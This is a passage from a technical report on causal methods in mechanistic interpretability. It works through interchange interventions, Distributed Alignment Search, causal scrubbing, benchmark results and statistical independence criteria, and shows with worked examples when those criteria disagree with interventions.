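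The fourth row takes its values from two sources. Once the researcher has overwritten both P and Q, the clean input should not affect the output, so the small model predicts True for all 81 possible clean inputs. If the network also outputs True for all of them, and matches the small model for every other combination of counterfactual inputs, the eight neurons together shield the output from the input. The single-source patches test the arrows separately. For example, with the neurons for P held at one setting, changing the first two shapes of the clean input should not change the output.

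### Interchange intervention accuracy

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such patches in which the network's output matches the small model's prediction. The 81 inputs give 81² = 6,561 patches for each variable alone and 81³ = 531,441 for both together. The handmade network matches the prediction in all of them, so its accuracy is 100%.

If the clean and counterfactual inputs are the same, the patch changes nothing and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy. A network can score perfectly on this and still fail when the inputs differ. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) tested 50 networks on images of digits, where part of each image points to one digit and the network reports whether that digit is at least 5. Accuracy on new images of the usual kind could not show whether a network was reading the digits' shapes or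 their colours. The researchers' intended small model, which reads shapes, mispredicted the results of 52% of the interventions that changed at most two variables. These interventions included swapping digits, recolouring them and patching inside the network.

A score also has to be compared with a baseline. Suppose we wrongly align Q with neurons that do nothing. Patching them leaves the output at its clean value, which is still the predicted output whenever Q is the same on both inputs. Two random shapes match a third of the time, so Q is the same in (1/3)² + (2/3)² = 5/9 of cases, and the useless alignment scores 56%.

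Averaging can also hide the exceptions that matter for shielding. If we model the gate above as the chain A → B → Y and patch B, the prediction is right for three of the four pairs of inputs, a score of 75%. The one error comes from the direct arrow from A to Y, which the chain omits. Geiger and colleagues mention a measure proposed in 2019 that takes the largest discrepancy over all interventions, which suits a claim of shielding better than an average does. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach and separates the inputs on which a hypothesis works from those on which it fails.

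The accuracy measure is also weaker than the definition because it compares only outputs, while the definition requires the whole translated state to match, including the intermediate variables. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) criticises the measure for ignoring the small model's variables, mechanisms and graph. For instance, if we added a variable to the small model that never affects the output, and aligned it with neurons that don't affect the output either, every patch would match, whatever we claimed the neurons represent. The paper also objects that researchers have to propose a complete algorithm before they have studied the network. *PLOT* (2026), which describes a newer way to search for alignments, makes the related point that researchers test a procedure for where and how to intervene, and that this procedure doesn't specify which neural values stand for which values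 of the variable.

### Distributed Alignment Search

In the handmade network, each variable has its own neurons. This is rare in trained networks, where a neuron often helps to represent several concepts and a concept is often spread over many neurons. The variable may still lie along a direction in activation space.

Geiger and colleagues give a small example with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and an output that is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Two neurons store the inputs, but in coordinates tilted by 20 degrees:

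| Inputs | Neuron values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.940, −0.342) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (0.342, 0.940) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (1.282, 0.598) | 1 |

Suppose we patch the second input from a run on (0, 1) into a run on (1, 0). The network should then behave as if its inputs were (1, 1). Copying the second neuron's value gives (0.940, 0.940), a state that no input produces, and the output stays at 0. If we instead undo the tilt, copy the second coordinate and restore the tilt, the state is (1.282, 0.598) and the output is 1.

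*Distributed Alignment Search* learns the rotation when nobody knows it in advance. Let h be a hidden vector on the clean input and h′ the same vector on the counterfactual input. The patch is

h_new = h + R Rᵀ(h′ − h)

where the columns of R are k perpendicular directions of length 1. It replaces the part of h that lies along these directions with the corresponding part of h′, and leaves the rest alone. In the example, R is the single direction (0.342, 0.940).

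The search starts from random directions, patches many pairs of inputs, compares the network's outputs with the small model's predictions, and adjusts R to reduce the error. The network's weights stay frozen. In a network trained on hierarchical equality, where the algorithm isn't apparent from the weights, this search found a rotation under which the small model is an abstraction of the network. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits work from 2023 with extending the method to large language models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes using it to find the variables that Llama uses to reason about cyclic concepts.

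A direction counts as a component here, so the search can supply an A or a B for a shielding test. But the search selects directions because patching them gives the predicted outputs, so the researcher has to check the result on inputs that the search did not use. *Parasite Features* (2026) notes that some definitions of abstraction let a network hold a variable's information only in a latent form. A flexible enough alignment map can also succeed for the wrong reasons.

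### Causal scrubbing

When a researcher patches B and leaves everything else alone, the components that the small model ignores keep processing the clean input. *Causal scrubbing*, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, also tests the claim that those components don't matter. It starts at the output and works backwards through every connection in the network:

- If the hypothesis calls a connection irrelevant, the method replaces the value it carries with the value from a random input.
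- If the hypothesis calls the connection relevant, the method replaces the value with one from a random input on which the small model's variable has the same value.

Each replacement value comes from a run that the method has scrubbed in the same way. In hierarchical equality, for example, if the first two shapes match on the clean input, the method can take the values of the neurons for P from any run in which those shapes also match. These replacements should not change the small model's output, so if the hypothesis is correct, the network should perform as well as before. The score is the share of its original performance that the network keeps.

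Unlike interchange interventions, causal scrubbing never changes the small model's variables, and the two methods can disagree in either direction. For example, suppose a network computes Y = B + A − C, where A, B and C all copy the input X, and the hypothesis is the chain X → B → Y. If we patch B alone, A and C cancel, so the output always equals the new value of B and interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. Causal scrubbing draws one random input for A and another for C, because both are irrelevant under the hypothesis. If X is equally often 0 and 1, A and C differ half the time, and the output is wrong in those runs, so the hypothesis fails. The researcher has to score each run separately, because comparing average outputs would miss the errors, which average to zero.

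Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose someone claims that each group of neurons in the handmade network stores the whole input, and that the output takes the last two shapes from the first group and the first two from the second, which is backwards. Causal scrubbing can swap a group's values only with those from a run in which the group stores the same thing, and under this hypothesis that means a run on the same input. It therefore never mixes different inputs, so the network keeps answering correctly and the false hypothesis gets a perfect score. Interchange interventions reveal the mistake. When we patch the first group from another input, the small model predicts an output based on that input's last two shapes, but the network uses its first two. Over all pairs of inputs, the small model and the network agree only 51% of the time,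 which is close to chance.

Causal scrubbing is therefore better at finding a leftover route from A to the output, provided that the hypothesis is specific about what B represents. A vague hypothesis is harder to refute, because the more information it says B carries, the fewer replacements the method can make. Causal scrubbing can also require a lot of computation. Each component gets a separate sample for every later component that reads from it, so the number of samples can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

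### Finding variables in language models

Hierarchical equality has a known answer, but nobody knows in advance which variables a language model uses. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods for finding them. One of its two tracks tests how well each method locates a particular variable from a small causal model in the language model. The main score is interchange intervention accuracy on prompts that the language model answers correctly without patching.

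One of the tasks is two-digit addition, where the variable is the carried 1. The clean prompt might be 17 + 25, which carries a 1, and the counterfactual prompt 30 + 47, which doesn't. If the method has found the carry, patching it should change the answer from 42 to 32.

In the multiple-choice task, the small model computes the position of the right answer, then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the clean prompt labels its options A to D, while the counterfactual prompt labels them P to S and has the right answer second. Patching the position should make the model answer B, the second letter on the clean prompt, whereas patching the answer letter should make it answer Q. Because the letter has to come from the prompt, the small model has a direct arrow from the prompt to the answer in addition to the path through the position. Under this hypothesis, the position does not shield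 the answer from the prompt.

Besides Distributed Alignment Search, Mueller and colleagues tried several simpler methods. Three learn which units to patch from a fixed list of neurons, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) or features of a sparse autoencoder (a separate network that represents activations using many features, few of them active at once). The crudest patches the whole vector. The table gives the accuracy in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

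| Method | Answer position, Gemma-2 | Answer letter, Gemma-2 | Carry, Llama-3.1 | Carry, Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed Alignment Search | 79 (96) | 95 (100) | 52 (66) | 31 (37) |
| Neurons | 56 (76) | 89 (100) | 52 (64) | 33 (45) |
| Principal components | 55 (74) | 63 (79) | 47 (61) | 33 (45) |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48 (57) | 76 (89) | 41 (60) | 32 (46) |
| Whole vector | 43 (69) | 62 (100) | 35 (46) | 30 (36) |

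Distributed Alignment Search did best overall, as we might expect, since it is the only method that builds its directions to fit the small model. Sparse autoencoder features were generally no better than ordinary neurons. Patching the whole vector found the answer letter perfectly in the best layer but did much worse on the position, because it moves every variable stored in that vector at once. A perfect score from patching a whole vector therefore shows only that the variable is somewhere in the vector.

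No method clearly found a carry variable. Results were at chance on Gemma-2 and showed only faint signs of success on Llama-3.1. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Llama-3.1 represents a number as a single token, while Gemma-2 uses one token per digit. The models may add without a carry variable, or they may store it in a form that no rotation can isolate.

The benchmark also includes the Mary-and-John task, for which Mueller and colleagues tried to separate the name and position signals in GPT-2 small's S-Inhibition heads. When they could patch only whole heads, the best assignment gave the position to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and the name to head 8.10. Distributed Alignment Search separated the signals better by using directions within the heads. It reduced the average squared error in predicting the logit difference from 2.26 to 1.93 for the position and from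 2.67 to 2.19 for the name. This modest improvement suggests that a whole head is too coarse a choice of B here. A head that carries both signals could fail a shielding test even if one direction inside it would pass.

These scores measure only how well a method locates one variable. Testing whether one located variable shields the output from another would require patching both at once, with values from different inputs, as in the fourth row of the hierarchical-equality table.

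*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on the benchmark, reports that methods using non-linear functions during training scored substantially higher than earlier ones. These methods can find variables that a rotation would miss, but their flexibility also makes it easier to fit the predicted outputs. A higher score from a non-linear map is therefore not necessarily stronger evidence that the network uses the variable.

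## Which independence criteria are used in interpretability?

Screening off sounds much like shielding, and it is easier to test because researchers can check it using values recorded while the network runs on ordinary data. Interpretability researchers use several independence criteria, but the variables they compare are often not components.

### Conditional mutual information

A and Y are *conditionally independent* given B if, for every value of B that occurs,

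P(A, Y | B) = P(A | B) × P(Y | B)

This is another way of writing the definition of screening off. *Conditional mutual information* measures how far a distribution departs from it. It is the average amount of information that A gives about Y when we already know B:

I(A; Y | B) = Σ P(a, b, y) log₂ [P(y | a, b) / P(y | b)], summed over a, b and y

The sum is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in one toss of a fair coin. It is zero exactly when A and Y are conditionally independent given B.

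Suppose B is 0 or 1 equally often. A matches B 90% of the time, Y matches B 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The table gives the probability of each combination.

| B | A | Y = 0 | Y = 1 | Chance that Y = 1, given A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.8 |

If we ignore B, A helps to predict Y. Y is 1 in 74% of cases when A is 1 and in 26% when A is 0, so A provides 0.17 bits of information about Y. Once we know B, the chance that Y is 1 doesn't depend on A, so every ratio in the formula is 1, every logarithm is 0, and the conditional mutual information is 0. If Y copied A instead, knowing B would leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Y. Knowing A as well would remove all of it, so the conditional mutual information would be 0.47 bits.

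With three binary variables, we can fill in a table like this by counting. But an attention head's output is a long vector, so two different prompts will almost never give B the same value. Researchers therefore have to make assumptions about the shape of the distribution or compare something simpler than whole activations.

### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses conditional independence to study when one agent's concepts translate into another's. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about some observable data but explain it with different *latent variables*, which are variables in a model that nobody observes directly. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses.

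Divide the data into two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) = 0.
- Redundancy: each part determines Λ by itself, so H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the remaining uncertainty about Λ in bits.

The variables compared are the two parts of the data, and the distribution is the one that both agents use to predict them.

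Wentworth and Lorell's example is a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Measuring either of two chunks of the gas that are some distance apart gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so the temperature is redundant. Once we know the temperature, the detailed motion of the molecules in one chunk gives us almost no information about the motion in the other, so the temperature also approximately satisfies the mediation condition. In the table above, B satisfies mediation between A and Y but isn't redundant, since knowing A leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about B and knowing Y leaves 0.72.

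The main theorem is that any latent variable that satisfies mediation determines any latent variable that satisfies redundancy. The exact case has a short proof. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ (mediation), and we can compute Λ′ from either one alone (redundancy). Then, given Λ, the copy of Λ′ computed from X₁ is independent of the copy computed from X₂. The two copies are always equal, so Λ′ is independent of itself given Λ. This is only possible if Λ′ is constant once Λ is fixed, which means that Λ determines Λ′.

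Bob's latent variable satisfies mediation by assumption. If Alice's is natural, it is redundant, so it must be a function of Bob's. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that Alice's latent variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's only if hers is natural. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, so for the guarantee to hold, Alice's must be a function of each.

The theorem also holds approximately. If the mediation condition fails by ε₁ bits and each redundancy condition by at most ε₂, then Λ determines Λ′ to within ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits. When the data has two parts, ε₁ is their conditional mutual information given Λ. In one worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the median result, and flips it another 1,000 times. Given the bias, the two batches are exactly independent. Knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the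 first batch's median, most of it from coins that are almost fair. By the theorem, the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

"Mediation" here is a statistical condition, not a causal one. One chunk of gas does not affect the other through the temperature. The condition also treats X₁ and X₂ symmetrically, whereas a cause and its effect are not interchangeable. X₁ even counts as a mediator between itself and X₂ in every distribution, because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it.

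We could apply the conditions to a network by taking A and the output as the two parts of the data and B as the latent variable. Mediation would then mean that B screens off A from the output. But redundancy would also require that we could determine B from A alone, which shielding doesn't require. In the Mary-and-John task, for example, a Name Mover's output depends on the name it copies, which we couldn't determine from a single S-Inhibition head.

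Wentworth and Lorell prove theorems and work through examples, but don't test the conditions on a neural network. In late 2023 and early 2024 they spent three or four months trying to build an image editor that would alter natural latents inside an image generator, and it didn't work very well. They didn't measure either condition in that project, so it provides little evidence about how often networks represent natural latents.

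### Scores after removing a circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues combine an intervention with a test of independence in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). They define a circuit as a set of connections between components, and they remove a published circuit by overwriting the values its connections carry. The replacement values usually come from a counterfactual input, but they are zeros for the induction circuit. The rest of the network still processes the clean prompt.

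Each prompt then has two scores, one for the full model and one for the model with the circuit removed. On the Mary-and-John task, the score is the correct name's logit minus the other name's. The null hypothesis is that the two scores are independent across the prompts in the task's dataset. Shi and colleagues reason that if the circuit performs all the computation relevant to the task, the remaining model's score should be unrelated to the full model's.

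They measure dependence with the *Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (HSIC). For each pair of prompts i and j, a function called a *kernel* gives the similarity k(i, j) of the full model's two scores. The same function gives the similarity l(i, j) of the remainder's two scores. After shifting both sets of similarities so that every row and column averages zero, we get

HSIC = the average of k(i, j) × l(i, j) over all pairs of prompts

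The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is large when prompts that get similar scores from the full model also get similar scores from the remainder. With a suitable kernel and unlimited data, it is zero only if the scores are independent, so it can detect nonlinear relationships that an ordinary correlation would miss.

An example with four prompts uses a crude kernel that gives 1 for equal scores and 0 for different ones. If the full model scores high on prompts 1 and 2 and low on 3 and 4, every similarity is +½ or −½ after the shift. If the remainder scores high and low on the same prompts, its similarities always have the same signs as the full model's, and HSIC is ¼. If it scores high on prompts 1 and 3 instead, the signs agree for half the pairs and HSIC is 0.

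Shi and colleagues use a *permutation test* to judge whether an HSIC value could be due to chance. They shuffle the full model's scores among the prompts, which destroys any real relationship, and recalculate HSIC many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose HSIC is at least as high as the real pairing's, and they reject independence if it is below 0.05. In the four-prompt example, a shuffle can arrange two high and two low scores in six ways, and two of these give the same HSIC as the real pairing, ¼. The p-value is therefore one third, so the test does not reject independence even though the two sets of scores are identical.

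The table gives results for four circuits that researchers found in trained transformers and two that the Tracr compiler built into networks. The docstring task is to predict the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

| Circuit | HSIC | p-value | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 0.001 | 0.669 | retained (pass) |
| Indirect object (Mary and John) | 0.001 | 0.01 | rejected (fail) |
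| Docstring | 0.001 | 0.01 | rejected (fail) |
| Greater-than | 0.000 | below 0.001 | rejected (fail) |
| Tracr, both circuits | 0.000 | 1.000 | retained (pass) |

HSIC depends on the scale of the scores and on the kernel, so we can't compare it between tasks. For example, HSIC is smaller for the greater-than circuit than for the induction circuit, but the evidence of dependence is stronger for the greater-than circuit.

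A circuit passes when the test fails to reject the null hypothesis, so too little data makes passing easier, as in the four-prompt example. This reverses the usual burden of proof, under which a researcher with too little data fails to show anything. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the test misses real dependence. The induction circuit's pass is therefore weaker evidence than the three failures.

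The test measures whether the remainder's score varies with the full model's, not how well the remainder does the task. A circuit can therefore also pass when the remainder does the task without it. Suppose the full model's lead for the right name varies between 2 and 5 logits, while the remainder's lead is exactly 3 on every prompt. The remainder always prefers the right name, so the circuit is not solely responsible for the task. But a constant is independent of everything, so HSIC is zero for the original data and for every shuffle, and the p-value is 1. Now suppose the remainder's lead is always a hundredth of the full model's. Given enough prompts, the circuit would fail, although the remainder contributes almost nothing.

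The Tracr results may be a harmless case of the same thing. The compiled networks presumably get every input right, in which case the full model's score never varies and the test can't fail. (The published pseudocode counts only the shuffles that beat the real value, which would give a p-value of 0 for constant scores. The reported value of 1 suggests that the actual calculation counted ties.)

Shi and colleagues also proposed tests that don't rely on independence. In the equivalence test, a circuit running alone should beat the full model on about half the prompts. The induction circuit did so on 3% of them, the greater-than circuit on 7%, the docstring circuit on 10% and the indirect-object circuit on 24%, so all four failed. The minimality test checks whether a circuit has connections that could be removed without much effect. About half of the connections in the greater-than circuit and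 a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit were dispensable.

Shi and colleagues also relaxed the independence test into one of *partial necessity*, which checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random set of connections of the same size. All four circuits passed when the random sets came from outside the circuit, but the docstring circuit failed when they came from the whole model. For the greater-than and indirect-object tasks, putting counterfactual values into the circuit did more damage than putting them into the entire model. This pattern disappeared when the replacement values were zeros, so they warn against judging a circuit by the damage alone.

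### Graphs from attention matrices

Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, test conditional independence between the tokens of a single input and use the results to draw a causal graph with one node for each token. They aim to recover how the input itself came about, for example how the movies a person has already watched influenced their later choices.

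Let M be the attention matrix in the last attention layer, where row i contains the weights with which token i attends to each token. The layer's output is Z = MV, where each row of V is the value vector of one token. Rohekar and colleagues treat the columns of V as repeated samples, which is how they get a distribution out of one input. If the tokens' values are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the covariance of the outputs is

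C = M Mᵀ

They then compare this with a linear causal model, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise. Solving such a model gives a matrix of the total effects of each noise term on each variable, and they interpret M as that matrix.

From C they calculate *partial correlations*, which measure how strongly two tokens are still correlated after we subtract what other tokens predict about them. If the variables are normally distributed, a partial correlation of zero means conditional independence. Suppose three tokens have these attention weights:

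| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 attends to | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 attends to | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Token 3 attends to | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The formula for C gives a correlation of 0.71 between tokens 1 and 2, 0.58 between tokens 2 and 3, and 0.41 between tokens 1 and 3. The partial correlation of tokens 1 and 3 given token 2 is proportional to

0.41 − 0.71 × 0.58 = 0

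A causal discovery algorithm would therefore link token 1 to token 2 and token 2 to token 3, but not token 1 to token 3. Yet in this layer, token 3 reads token 1's value directly, with a weight of 0.25. The method treats that weight as influence arriving through token 2. So two tokens can be unlinked in the graph even when the network has a direct route between them.

When two tokens pass the independence test, Rohekar and colleagues conclude that neither directly causes the other in the process that produced the input. The algorithm usually can't determine the direction of every link, so it returns a set of graphs that fit the results, including graphs with hidden common causes. The researchers prove that the true graph is in this set only under three strong assumptions: a causal model generated each input, each token's output embedding represents it uniquely, and every independence in the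 data reflects the graph rather than a coincidence.

The assumption that the values are uncorrelated is also doubtful, because by the last layer each token's value already contains information about the others. Rohekar and colleagues appeal to the central limit theorem, but that theorem concerns the shape of a sum's distribution and doesn't make tokens uncorrelated.

They tested the graphs by using them to explain predictions. Their algorithm searches for the smallest set of tokens whose removal changes the model's answer. On 60-token movie reviews that the language model BERT had classified as positive or negative, it had to remove 3.5 tokens on average. Two methods that use the attention weights directly had to remove 6.4 and 13.1. For one negative review, the other methods picked "bad" along with "pizza" or "cinema", while the new algorithm picked "bad" and "but". In a movie recommender,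 the new algorithm found a smaller set than the simpler of the two methods in about 25% of viewing histories and a larger one in about 10%.

These results show that the graphs help find influential tokens, but not that the individual links are correct. A graph over tokens also can't show whether one head shields the output from another, because it doesn't include the heads.

### Features that track one concept

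Independence also matters when researchers choose the components. Suppose a feature is active when a sentence is positive and is unrelated to the sentence's tense or topic. A researcher might conclude that changing the feature will change only the sentiment. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this inference in the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

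The study used about 382,000 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, all generated from a grammar and labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). The grammar made it possible to control how strongly these concepts were correlated, for instance by making science sentences more likely to be positive. The study then trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the models' activations and compared the resulting features with the labels.

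One of their measures is *disentanglement*. Let Rᵢⱼ be the importance of feature i for predicting concept j, scaled so that a feature's importances add up to 1. Then

Dᵢ = 1 + Σ Rᵢⱼ log Rᵢⱼ, summed over the concepts j

If the base of the logarithm is the number of concepts, the score D is 1 when the feature helps to predict only one concept and 0 when it helps equally with all of them. This criterion is looser than conditional independence because it depends on which features are useful to a classifier. A high score suggests that the feature carries information about only one concept in the dataset's sentences.

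Disentanglement was high for every type of autoencoder. The converse property, that each concept is concentrated in a single feature, was much weaker. A classifier generally needed about ten features before its accuracy on a concept stopped improving. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that changing a feature might not affect its own concept but would rarely affect others.

To test this, they took the feature most correlated with each concept value, such as positive sentiment, and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. A classifier on the model's last layer measured how the log-odds of every concept value changed. They defined

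selectivity = (effect on the target) / (sum of the effects on values of other concepts)

ignoring the signs of the effects. The table gives the mean selectivity when the correlation between two concept values in the autoencoder's training data was 0.1 and when it was 0.9. A Top-K autoencoder allows only a fixed number of features to be active at once, and a shift autoencoder learns from the differences between pairs of sentences.

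| Autoencoder | Pythia-70M, 0.1 | Pythia-70M, 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B, 0.1 | Gemma-2-2B, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

All the means are below 1, so the unintended effects together typically exceeded the intended one. The unintended effects are summed over every value of the three other concepts, however, so the target could still be the value that changed most. Some individual features were much more selective than the average, but high disentanglement did not predict selective control. Stronger correlations in the training data did not consistently reduce selectivity, which rose in four of the six comparisons.

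Mueller and colleagues also measured *concept independence*, which is defined by interventions rather than statistics. It compares a concept's response to interventions on its own feature with its total response to interventions on other concepts' features. The mean scores were between 0.23 and 0.76, so concepts often responded to features that were supposed to represent other concepts.

Showing that two features don't interact is not enough to show that they control different concepts. When Mueller and colleagues changed two features at once, the sum of their separate effects predicted the joint effect almost perfectly, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00. The features barely interacted, yet each one still changed several concepts.

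Another possible explanation is that the researchers changed the wrong features. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier work finding that the features that detect a concept in the input are mostly different from those that control it in the output. A feature chosen for its correlation with the labels probably detects the concept, and its correlations with other concepts are a poor guide to the effects of changing it.

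## When do independence criteria and interventions disagree?

An independence test on recorded activations can falsely indicate that B shields the output from A, because A and the output can be independent given B even when A has a direct effect. The test can also miss real shielding, since A and the output can remain strongly dependent given B. Both errors can occur with only a few binary variables.

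### Screening off without shielding

Let A be a fair bit, meaning that it is 0 or 1 equally often, and let B copy it:

B = A

Y = A + B

Once we know B, we know A, so A gives no further information about Y. The conditional mutual information I(A; Y | B) is 0, so B screens A off from Y. But if we hold B at 0 and change A from 0 to 1, Y goes from 0 to 1. If we hold B at 1, the same change takes Y from 1 to 2. A's direct effect is 1 in both cases, so B does not shield Y from A.

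The recorded data contain only two combinations, A = B = 0 and A = B = 1. The direct effect is a comparison with a combination that never occurs, such as A = 1 with B = 0. A network that computed Y = 2B would produce the same recordings, and in that network B would shield Y from A. More recordings would not help us tell the two networks apart.

An imperfect copy causes nearly the same problem. Suppose B differs from A in a random 1% of cases. Given B, we can now work out A from Y, so the conditional mutual information equals our uncertainty about A when we know B:

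−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits

A's direct effect is still 1, the same as B's. If A and B differed in one case in a million, the figure would be about 0.00002 bits and A's direct effect would still be 1.

In *Quantifying causal influences* (2012), Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues make the same objection to conditional mutual information as a measure of causal strength. If one cause of Y is a copy of another, the measure is zero however strongly the copy influences Y. They also describe two time series that each copy the other's previous value. *Transfer entropy*, a measure based on conditional mutual information, is zero in both directions because each series' own past already predicts its next value.

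Measures in bits also depend on how often events occur. *Direct and Indirect Effects – An Information Theoretic Perspective* (Schamberg, Xie and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lottery. Winning changes a person's spending a great deal, but so few people win that the mutual information between the lottery and spending is close to zero. The 0.08 bits above is likewise small because A and B rarely differ, and it doesn't measure how much A matters when they do.

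The Name Mover heads in GPT-2 small may be a real example. Several of them copy the same name and add to its score. If a researcher recorded only which name each head copied, one head's record would nearly determine another's. The first head would then appear to screen off the second from the output, although both contribute to it.

### Shielding without screening off

Now let the input contain two independent fair bits, X and W:

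A = X

C = X

B = A AND W

Y = B + C

```
            W
            ↓
  X → A  →  B  →  Y
  ↓               ↑
  C ──────────────┘
```

Only B takes A as an input. If we hold B fixed and change A, Y doesn't change, so B shields Y from A. If we don't hold B fixed, changing A changes Y by 1 whenever W is 1.

In the recorded data, though, A and Y are strongly dependent given B. Subtracting B from Y gives C, which always equals A, so Y and B together reveal A completely. The conditional mutual information is therefore our uncertainty about A when we know only B. In the quarter of cases where B is 1, A must be 1 and there is no uncertainty. In the other three quarters, A is 1 a third of the time, which is an uncertainty of 0.92 bits:

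I(A; Y | B) = 0.75 × 0.92 ≈ 0.69 bits

So a pair with no direct effect scores 0.69 bits, while the near copy, with a direct effect of 1, scores 0.08 bits. Ranking pairs of components by this measure would put these two in the wrong order.

The dependence comes from X, which affects both A and C. Epidemiologists deal with a common cause by comparing cases in which it has the same value. If age affects both treatment and recovery, they compare treated and untreated patients of the same age. This fails in a network because A has only one value for any given input. If we condition on the whole input, the conditional mutual information is correctly 0 in the second example, but it is also 0 in the first example and for any other components.

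### Determinism and faithfulness

Both errors arise because every activation is a function of the same input. One component's value can therefore determine another's, which hides a direct effect. The shared input can also make two components strongly correlated even when there is no connection between them.

The first error has a name in *causal discovery*, which tries to work out a causal graph from data and relies on *d-separation*, a rule for reading independences off a graph. *On the Logic of Causal Models* (Geiger and Pearl, 2013, first presented in 1988) illustrates the rule with rain that wets a pavement, on which John may slip. (Dan Geiger is not the Geiger of *Causal Abstraction*.) Given the state of the pavement, the rain and the slip are independent. A broken pipe can also wet the pavement. Rain and broken pipes are unrelated, but once we know that the pavement is wet, learning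 that it hasn't rained makes a broken pipe more likely.

A set of variables S d-separates A from Y if it blocks every path between them, whichever way the arrows point. It blocks a path in two situations:

- The path goes through a variable in S, and its arrows don't meet head to head there.
- Two arrows on the path meet head to head at a variable, and S contains neither that variable nor anything downstream of it.

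Geiger and Pearl prove that this rule finds exactly the independences that hold in every distribution fitting the graph. A particular distribution may have others. *Faithfulness* is the assumption that it doesn't, so that every independence in the data corresponds to a d-separation. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) gives the classic violation as effects that cancel along different paths, which this report calls masking. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) adds violations caused by XOR and deterministic relations.

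In our second example, the path A ← X → C → Y avoids B, so B doesn't d-separate A from Y, and the graph correctly predicts that they are dependent given B. The mistake is to infer from this dependence that A has a direct route to Y. The first example violates faithfulness because A and Y are independent given B, even though the arrow from A to Y means that no set of other variables can d-separate them.

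Such a violation can make a discovery algorithm miss a variable's causes. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) discusses a chain that in our notation is A → B → Y, where B is a function of A. We also assume that Y depends on some noise. A and Y are independent given B. But B is constant given A, so B and Y are also independent given A, although B causes Y directly. The widely used PC algorithm removes the link between two variables if it finds that they are independent given other variables, so here it would remove Y's links to both A and B.

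A faithful graph, one whose d-separations match the independences among the variables, may not exist, in which case no algorithm can find it. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a list of numbers, their mean, and a variable Z that equals the mean plus noise. The individual numbers don't help to predict Z once the mean is known, and the mean doesn't help once the numbers are known. If both facts were d-separations in a graph, the numbers and the mean together would also be d-separated from Z. They can't be, because together they do help to predict Z, so no graph over these variables is faithful. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a forum post on interpretability, points out that the problem applies to neural networks, where every neuron is a deterministic function of the layer below.

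### Replies from the independence side

Geiger and Pearl extended d-separation to variables that are functions of their parents. They call the extension ID-separation, and later work calls it *D-separation*, with a capital D. It adds a third way to block a path, in which the conditioning set S determines the value of a variable on the path. In the chain A → B → Y, {A} determines B, so it blocks the path from B to Y, and the rule correctly finds B and Y independent given A.

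*A Graph-Based Inference Method for Conditional Independence* (2013) gives a procedure for checking this. For each deterministic variable outside S, we replace its outgoing arrows with arrows from its parents. In the chain, the arrow from B to Y becomes an arrow from A to Y. B now connects to Y only through A, which is in S.

D-separation doesn't account for the independence in our first example. The graph shows that A determines B, but not that B also determines A, because that depends on the function, which the graph doesn't specify.

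Garrabrant and colleagues replace the graph with a *factored space*. They start with a list of independent sources of randomness, called factors, and treat every variable as a function of them. A variable's *history* is roughly the smallest set of factors it depends on. Conditioning can enlarge a variable's history. If we flip two coins, the first coin's history contains only its own factor. If we then learn that both coins landed the same way, each result determines the other, and the first coin's history contains both factors.

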